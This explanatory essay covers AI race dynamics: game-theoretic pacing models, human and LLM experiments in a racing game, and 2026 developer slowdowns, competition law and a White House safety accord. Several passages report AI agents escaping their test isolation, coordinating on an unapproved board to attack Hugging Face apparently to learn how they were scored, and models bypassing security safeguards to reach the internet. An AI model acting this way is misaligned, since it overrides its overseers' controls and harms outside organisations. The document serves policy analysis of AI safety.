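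A discount rate of 3 per cent a year is low for a business. At 10 per cent, the common hurdle would rise to about 0.83 per cent a month, slightly above the hurdle that produced 12 per cent risk in the table. The labs' ideal rule would then leave about twice as much risk as Gan reports. Even at 3 per cent, the rule leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone besides the labs, so the public would probably want more caution than the labs would agree on.

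Rivalry can also make firms wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that some firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Waiting to learn makes sense when the failure is a chatbot giving bad advice, since a competitor can see the mistake and fix its own product. That reason to wait doesn't exist in Gan's model, where the first catastrophe destroys every lab, so none can learn from it.

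## Can rivals hold back without making an agreement?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic also preferred that outcome but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did. The legal publication Lawfare notes that US antitrust law might also prohibit a detailed agreement between competitors about when to bring products to market.

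Rivals might still hold back without promising anything, each slowing down because it expects the others to respond in kind. The models in the last section cannot show whether this would work, because their firms choose only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any moment in response to each other.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

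Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as possible). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, and the higher of the two capabilities is the frontier. A safety threshold, which represents the most capable system that current safety research can handle, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Neither firm can speed it up.

A disaster cannot happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further past it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm was in front. Pausing does not end the danger immediately, because existing systems remain risky until safety catches up.

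A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns a yearly profit of

e^(αA − βB), where α > β > 0.

Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit by a proportion α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers that profit by a proportion β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

In this invented example, a unit of capability is a year's progress at full speed, g is 0.5, α is 0.5 and β is 0.3. If both firms race, their profits grow by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, or about 20 per cent a year. If both move at half speed, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year. The firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year. The discount rate has to exceed 20 per cent, because otherwise the profits of firms that raced for ever would have an infinite present value.

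### When pacing together beats racing together

Suppose the firms start level, exactly at the safety threshold. They can both race at speed 1, or both pace, advancing at speed g so that the frontier never passes the threshold.

A profit that starts at 1 a year, grows at rate m, loses value at discount rate r and faces a constant hazard λ has a total expected value of 1/(r − m + λ). If both firms pace, growth is g(α − β) and there is no hazard. If both race, growth is α − β and the hazard is λ. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

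r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or ten percentage points a year. Racing is therefore in the firms' interest only if the hazard is below 0.1, roughly a 10 per cent chance of disaster each year.

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising hazard does.

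This standard is lenient because the firms count only their own lost profits. With a hazard of 0.05 a year, racing is worth 6.7 years of current profit to each firm and pacing is worth 5. Both firms prefer racing, so it would not count as a race to the bottom, even though the chance of a disaster within ten years is 39 per cent.

### What each firm does when the other moves

Two firms may fail to pace even when both would gain from it. To find out whether they would pace, Fudenberg and Koh define strategies for every position the firms could be in, including those in which one is ahead.

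Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. A firm that is ahead may race a little further, but then holds back until its rival catches up, unless it is so far beyond the threshold that it does better to race forever. Firms that are level race while they are below the threshold and advance at the threshold's pace once they reach it. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, and if they are far above it, they race.

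In the example, with a hazard of 0.15, "far above" means more than about half a unit. From there the firms would have to pause for about a year. The lost growth and the danger in the meantime would outweigh what they gained, so two firms that wait too long to start pacing never do so.

Which strategies are equilibria depends on the effective hazard, and there are three cases.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
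|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.10 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.10 to 0.25 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.25 | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is the condition derived above. A firm can always guarantee itself at least the value of racing, because its rival cannot go faster than full speed. If that value exceeds the value of pacing, no threat or hint from the rival will hold the firm back.

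The upper cutoff for the hazard is 0.25. It comes from the case where a firm at the threshold is slightly ahead of a rival that races whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed g, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, or 0.25, but it faces no danger until the rival catches up. When the hazard is above 0.25, the leader gains by slowing, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, as in the stag hunt earlier. With a hazard of 0.15, each firm gets 5 if both pace and 4 if both race, and in either case neither has a reason to change its strategy alone. A harsher rule, under which both firms race forever after any breach, can sustain pacing only under the same condition, so it doesn't help firms that face a lower hazard.

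Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. With g at 0.8 they fall to 0.04 and 0.10, so a hazard of 0.15 is high enough to rule out the racing strategy. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, faster safety research also raises the speed at which firms can advance without danger, so they give up less by pacing. Gan, by contrast, found that more productive safety research made labs race faster because it made speed less dangerous.

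### Why a parametric firm races

Suppose both firms are pacing, the hazard is 0.15, and firm A considers racing. If A takes B's speed as fixed, it expects its lead to grow forever. Its profit would then grow at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 a year, making racing worth 1/(0.3 − 0.35 + 0.15) = 10. Pacing is worth only 5, so A races. But B then races too, and the value of A's position falls to 4.

A can make this mistake just by assuming that B will stay where it is, even if A is careful and right about the danger. If A expects B to catch up, it compares 4 with 5 and keeps pacing.

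With these profits, a parametric firm races whenever the hazard is below (1 − g)α, or 0.25, if its rival is pacing. Two firms deciding together would race only if the hazard were below 0.10. The difference, (1 − g)β, is the harm that each firm's extra speed does to the other's profit. Under Lindblom's definition, a parametric firm does not consider this kind of harm.

If its rival is equally capable and already racing, a parametric firm has no reason to slow down, however high the hazard. The rival's capability would still set the frontier, so slowing down would lose the firm profit without reducing the danger.

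A leader's decision depends heavily on how it expects its rival to respond. Suppose a firm at the threshold leads its rival by three months of full-speed progress. If it slows to speed g, the rival catches up after six months. With a hazard of 0.15 again, the leader's choice is worth the following, in years of its current profit.

| What happens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| The leader slows, and the rival paces once it has caught up | 4.66 |
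| The leader never slows | 4.00 |
| The leader slows, and the rival keeps racing | 3.82 |

This slowdown fails the first section's test for parametric adjustment, because the leader loses 0.18 if its rival is committed to racing. Tacit restraint is therefore a form of manipulated adjustment, even though nobody negotiates. Slowing down is still worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least a 22 per cent chance that the rival will slow down too, because the leader gains 0.66 if that happens.

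Both firms can hold back even if only one of them reasons in this way. Suppose B matches A's speed out of habit. If A knows this, A will hold back, and so will B. If each firm instead chooses its best response to the other's current speed, both will race.

The firms also have to agree roughly on the danger. If A puts the hazard at 0.05 and B puts it at 0.15, A will race, and B will gain nothing by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh consider only two firms, but in a larger industry a single unworried developer near the frontier could probably remove the others' reason to slow down.

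### Progress that rivals cannot see

A firm cannot respond to progress it does not know about, and the leading AI developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between when a firm builds a capability and when it deploys that capability and its rival sees it. A firm that secretly starts racing does so for L years while its rival is still pacing. When the rival reacts, the first firm has a lead of L × (1 − g), which it keeps because both then race at the same speed.

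In the example, with a hazard of 0.15, breaking away in secret is worth

10 − 6e^(−0.1L).

With no lag, a developer that abandons pacing gets 4, the value of open racing. With a one-year lag it gets 4.57, still less than the 5 from pacing. With a two-year lag it gets 5.09, so pacing collapses. Pacing can hold with a lag of up to about 22 months, but this limit depends heavily on the danger.

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
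|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.11 | 4.8 | 5 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 5 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 5 | 55 months |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 5 | No limit |

Secrecy does the most to undermine restraint when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Less secrecy makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. With any lag, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to race, however great the danger, because neither can reduce it alone.

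Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the lag. A company that let METR report on its unreleased models would give its rivals less reason to fear a secret lead. But a company that can delay or redact a report can bring back part of the lag. METR's presence would also do little if companies thought the hazard was below the lower cutoff.

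The game's assumption that a model is harmless until its developer deploys it is too optimistic, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. If unreleased models can cause a disaster, a firm that races in secret takes on that risk before it earns any extra profit. Secret racing would then be less tempting than the table implies, but more dangerous to everyone else when it did happen.

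*Racing to Ruin* deals with a harder kind of restraint, in which a firm that stops developing can never restart. Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the frontier always ends up between two points. The lower point is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper point is where a firm would stop if it assumed at every moment that its rival's technology had just frozen. A firm that assumes this is close to a parametric actor, though Lindblom's parametric actor may also adapt to moves it expects. With the numbers behind one of the paper's charts, the lower point is at about 1.9 units of progress and the upper point at about 3.5.

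The firms stop by the upper point because each knows that the other will see it stop and do the same. If firms are slow to learn of a stop, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain to happen eventually. If firms learn of a stop quickly enough, and payoffs meet a further technical condition, both always stop eventually. They still go past the upper point, by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay, because each wants the other to stop first.

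Detecting a rival's actions faster can also make restraint harder. Suppose each firm suspects that the other might never stop. If one firm stops, quick detection lets its rival respond soon, but it also means that each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. When trust is moderate, shortening the detection delay can first eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, and restore it only once detection becomes very fast.

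### How people play a racing game

The firms in these games are assumed to know the danger and calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some failed a test of the rules or dropped out, and the main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs.

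Each participant ran an imaginary company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice and progress. Safe development advanced a company by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Players also earned a small sum each round, shown here for the player choosing the row.

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
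|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, which gives nine rounds on average. The player who had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. A winner or tied player could then lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair's group.

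If both players play safe for nine rounds, each gets 59 units. If both always play unsafe, each can expect 61 units in the 10 per cent group, 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group. Pairs in the two riskier groups therefore do much better if both play safe. But each player also has an incentive to play unsafe. In the 90 per cent group, a single unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe wins the race and raises a player's expected earnings from 59 to 99 units.

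Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but 56 per cent of moves were unsafe in both groups. They also expected people's attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, and it did not. They added the 10 per cent group after seeing how the first two groups behaved. In that group, 64 per cent of moves were unsafe, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

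Tacit restraint was therefore weak even where it would have brought large gains. But strangers who meet once for about nine rounds have little time to develop it, and some may not have worked out how much they stood to lose.

The researchers found the other patterns through exploratory analysis after their predictions had failed, so these findings are more likely to be flukes. The clearest was that people reacted to their rivals. An unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 2.7. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then choose unsafe about 65 per cent of the time.

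This figure applies to players who had themselves just played safe, and it depends on the statistical method. In the preregistered analysis, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout, the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.3, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

Players who were behind also played unsafe more often. After a round in which both had played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. After the player's own unsafe move, this pattern disappeared and may have reversed, so the paper's title is broader than its evidence supports. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these links as causal, because every move depends on the whole history of the race.

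The researchers then simulated a population of players who copy whichever strategies earn most. Some always play safe, some always play unsafe, and the rest copy the rival's last move after starting either safe or unsafe. With their main settings, almost all moves are unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 or 60 per cent, but only about 2 per cent are when it is 90 per cent. People's behaviour changed far less as the risk rose, and the simulation came closest to it when its players gave little weight to earnings and often switched strategy at random.

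Copying could encourage restraint as well as undermine it, because players were also more likely to play safe after their rival did. A company that knew its rivals behaved this way would have a reason to play safe first. But a player may copy an unsafe move to keep up, which is parametric, or to discourage the rival from making more unsafe moves, which is not. The recorded choices look the same in both cases.

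### AI models in the same game

In an August 2026 follow-up, AI models played the game against copies of themselves. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human participants. The team included both researchers from the original experiment. The table shows six of the models, and its last column gives the piece of information that best predicted a player's next unsafe move.

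| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Best predictor of an unsafe move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Who was ahead, and by how much |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | The rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | The maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stood out |
| People | 56% | The rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | The maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | The maximum risk |

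GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe almost as often as people did, but apparently for different reasons, judging by its moves. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so its average unsafe rate of 33 per cent doesn't reflect how it played at either level.

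People also varied more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and people's games included all of them. All of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two of these patterns, both of which began with each side making a safe move.

The number of rivals had no consistent effect. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. In most of the formal models in the last section, extra competitors add risk. These races are a weak test of that result, because adding players also changed the payoffs and each condition had only ten races.

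Small changes in the instructions greatly affected how the models played. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive they were playing was cautious or bold. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher under the boldest description than under the most cautious, depending on the model. By contrast, human players' own attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played.

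It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. Presenting the same game as a different story changed its unsafe play by up to 34 points. The larger models may do better, but the researchers did not give them the same test.

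### How far the players resemble companies

The participants took about 20 minutes and earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. A frontier developer has billions of dollars at stake and investors to satisfy, which could make holding back harder than it was for the participants. It also has a board, lawyers and staff who may object to cutting corners, and it expects to face the same few rivals for years, which could make holding back easier. We cannot learn from the experiment which of these influences is stronger.

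The danger also differs in who it affects. In the experiment, an unsafe player risked only its own winnings, and only if it won or tied. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, one firm's speed can end both firms' profits, so each has a reason to care how fast the other goes. Companies that believe a disaster would hurt them all might be more willing to hold back than the participants were.

Participants in the experiment saw every move their rival made, labeled "safe" or "unsafe", while developers rarely see one another's testing. This visibility probably made reciprocity easier than it would be among developers, yet people still played unsafe more than half the time.

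AI models are poorer stand-ins for companies, because the same model can look careful or reckless depending on how someone describes the game. Pham and colleagues say that the game does not fully model a real AI company, but is useful because it gives researchers control. Researchers can change one condition at a time and see whether play changes, which they cannot do with OpenAI or Google. The results are therefore more useful for suggesting how companies might react to each other than for estimating how often they will cut safety work.

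## What happened when developers tried to slow down in 2026?

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work twice, with no agreement between them. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, restraint can last only if each firm expects the other to respond to it, so what rivals did after each slowdown matters. The events are hard to interpret because both companies were also finding faults in their own models, which is a reason to slow down regardless of what rivals do.

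### A break-in and a petition

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei argued in September that this was not much comfort, because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He wanted every frontier developer to act as if the attack had happened to it.

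*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that other developers soon disclosed incidents too. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment. These reports came within weeks, so the companies probably looked because of what had happened at OpenAI. If so, Lindblom's kind of correction was working, because one developer's mistake prompted others to check without anyone organising it, although checking old tests is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

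In the same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that each company "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means advancing capabilities slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

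The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. These people help set the industry's pace, and they were reporting that they could not easily slow it alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said more strongly in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

The petition was an attempt to change rivals' conduct through a third party, which Lindblom called indirect manipulation. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a further reason for signing. He thought the statement would help create common knowledge that the industry might need a way to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and also knows that the others know it. In a stag hunt this can decide the outcome, because a developer that is willing to keep testing if its rival does will do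 so only if it is fairly confident that its rival is willing too. But signing took little effort and committed no company to anything.

### OpenAI slows first

On Friday 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. The next Tuesday, OpenAI said it was pausing some of its own work. It could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. In Fortune's newsletter that day, Kahn (2026) described a two-week pause in training and new security controls following the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra.

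OpenAI slowed down knowing that Anthropic, its closest rival, meant to carry on, while both companies were preparing to go public. Its decision meets the first section's test for parametric adjustment because it had reasons to pause that did not depend on Anthropic's response. Its own framework required stronger safeguards, and it was losing safety staff, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the company's shorter tests the year before. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. A developer that takes its rivals' conduct as given may still have reason to slow down, since it competes with them for researchers as well as customers.

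The slowdown was brief. OpenAI announced Astra in early September, the day before Stratechery published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought pacing should be measured by whether companies give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety, not by a fixed length of time. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had taken enough time.

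About two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic temporarily changed its own pace. Fortune (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards. He welcomed the changes but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and serious preventative controls still seemed to him to be missing.

The order of events fits the idea that restraint spreads from one developer to another. Anthropic saw no need to pause on 14 August, OpenAI slowed on the 18th, and Anthropic slowed by 2 September. But Anthropic was still finding incidents in its own tests, and these alone could explain the change. Or OpenAI's pause might have made it easier for Anthropic to slow down, because a company loses fewer customers by pausing while its main rival is pausing too. That would be a parametric reaction to a slower rival,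 and neither company would have had to intend it. Google, Meta and xAI are not known to have slowed.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei proposed a plan for the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack.

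He had thought little of the calls for a pause in 2023, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he argued, models were capable enough to show researchers what goes wrong, and an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

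His plan had three steps:

- Every frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company, as Anthropic promised to do on its own.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic's offer to evaluators was meant to change rivals' conduct by example and through governments, although the company could also expect some benefit if nobody copied it. The other two steps are negotiations, one between companies and one between states. Amodei presented the evaluators as key to verifying any promise about pace, since a developer is unlikely to slow down for a rival whose work it cannot see.

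Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the move a rare moment of agreement between competing labs, but saw other forces still pushing for acceleration. Altman matched the pledge on evaluators the same day, and Musk praised the essay. Hassabis had already given a pause his conditional support in January. An industry agreement would need such support, but it commits Google to nothing until the others move. None of the three offered to slow down immediately. OpenAI did delay training its most powerful models in September, but only after an internal model had bypassed its security safeguards and gained access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

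Critics suspected that rules on pace would protect the companies already in front. Karpf made this point about Anthropic in September. In August, David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, had mocked Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American state offices that issue driving licences. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending rules to its own advantage.

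How justified the suspicion is depends on the rule. Compulsory audits cost a small company a larger share of its budget than they cost Anthropic, and a limit on everyone's speed would also tend to preserve the companies' current order. But the AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. Under that rule, a follower below the level could continue at full speed while the leaders waited, so the leaders would give up the most.

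### What competition law allows

Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination that would affect the pace of development are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The main obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts treat a plain agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal without asking whether it did any harm, and executives can go to prison for it. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to release a model before March, a court might well treat that as an agreement to limit output.

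Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court held that competitors may not suppress competition on the grounds that it is dangerous, and said they should take such arguments to Congress. Developers who agreed to slow down for safety would be making a similar argument. They might still win, because courts are more lenient towards agreements on technical standards, where they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to test every model for help with biological weapons would be much safer legally than an agreement on launch dates.

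A company can legally slow down by itself. Its rivals can then do the same, because the Sherman Act applies to agreements and courts accept that a few large companies will watch each other and often act alike. Companies can also lobby together for a law that would bind them all, even if that law would reduce competition.

Public signals are riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts, because its chief executive had told investors on a call how the company would behave if its only rival competed less aggressively on price. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude. An essay in which a chief executive offers to slow down if others do is somewhat similar. Amodei took less risk, because he gave safety reasons, promised his first step unconditionally and asked governments to make the rules.

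Competition law therefore discourages the negotiations that might end a race, while still allowing developers to keep it going by reacting to each other separately. A developer that wants its rivals to slow down has to set an example or lobby, without knowing whether either will work.

Congress can grant exemptions from antitrust law. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, and companies that keep to them have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Informal approval from officials is not enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol, ruling that officials' knowledge of the scheme did not make it legal.

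### The White House accord

On 29 September six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" was President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to systems that surpass people (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The companies accepted four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models did not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that these controls worked, an independent outside auditor or evaluator would also check them, and a committee of independent directors would oversee all of it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

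The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

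This was negotiation, and it brought together the leading American developers, which the essays had not managed. But they agreed on auditing and set no limit on speed, so the accord does not slow the race in Gan's model. Antitrust law may partly explain the lack of a limit, since companies can discuss safety checks with much less legal risk than release dates. The regular meetings could in time give developers a place to talk about pace, but Trump's approval would not protect them from antitrust law if they agreed on launch dates there.

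Nobody slowed down that day. OpenAI held its annual developer conference and launched products, including a personal assistant, meant to let AI work longer and more independently. OpenAI must have prepared these launches well before the accord, so they are weak evidence of whether the accord would change its later conduct. According to Basu, the New York Times reported during Altman's speech that people inside OpenAI had warned its executives about safety months before the first break-ins, and that the executives had dismissed the warnings.

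Basu also reports that Altman put off OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". That might relieve some commercial pressure, because a private company does not have to report to public shareholders every quarter. However, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing and warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

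### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Eleven days later, Amodei published his second essay and announced several measures.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The company planned to use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it was also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects that included alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic planned to wait 14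 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to research how to make later models more capable. It was also pausing general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

Amodei called these measures "first steps towards voluntarily following" a law he was proposing for the whole industry. The law would require developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and embedded evaluators, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. The government could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. The measures were therefore partly meant to change what rivals do, by lobbying and by showing that the rules were workable.

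These steps were also useful in themselves, because better protection for the weights is worth having even if every rival ignores it. Anthropic could apparently justify six weeks and a 14-day wait on its own, but it wanted the 60 to 90 days to apply to everyone. The difference roughly shows how much restraint the company was willing to accept without a response from rivals.

OpenAI matched Anthropic only in calling for rules. On the same day, Altman and Brockman published an essay proposing shared standards for more powerful models and limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz mentions OpenAI's September delay but no new delay like Anthropic's. By 5 December it was too early to know whether any rival would use the six weeks to catch up.

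Outsiders also had trouble checking what Anthropic had given up. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a sham. METR's staff at the company may be able to check whether the pause changed Anthropic's plans.

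### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

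Both could be right. A company that starts training six weeks late may release its next product about six weeks late and lose customers in the meantime. But its researchers can keep improving their methods and running smaller experiments, so the model they start in January will probably be better than the one they would have started in November, and most of the lost progress comes back. The estimate also measures only time. If Anthropic fixes a serious security flaw during those weeks, the delay will have been worth more than 3 days of waiting.

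Lifland expects more from waiting periods, if developers keep them up throughout the takeoff. His median estimates, which are very uncertain, are as follows.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal.

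A 14-day wait sets a developer back further as models improve. If a new model would make a company's research 20 per cent faster, the company could do 14 days of its current work in 11.7 days with the model, so the wait sets it back 2.3 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the wait sets the company back 7 days. The rule therefore slows a developer only a little today, but will slow it much more as AI takes over its research, which is also when the developer will be most tempted to drop the rule.

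Pausing general releases keeps new models away from people who might misuse them, but Anthropic can still build stronger ones. Rivals then see less of what it has built, which makes them more likely to fear a secret lead.

### Would slowing down help China?

In his November essay, Amodei rejected stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He estimated that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a six-week delay shortened that lead by the full six weeks, it would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. On this view, an American company that stopped would only change who builds AI.

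RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, put numbers on this kind of reasoning. If AI turns out well 80 per cent of the time when a careful developer gets there first, and 60 per cent of the time when anyone else does, then a careful developer that stopped alone would seem to make a good outcome less likely.

The numbers support the argument less than they seem to. If the careful developer has only a one in three chance of coming first, staying in the race raises the chance of a good outcome from 60 to about 67 per cent. That gain would disappear if its presence also made everyone else hurry, and Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the field. The argument is also about stopping, so it gives no reason to refuse a delay short enough to leave the developer in front.

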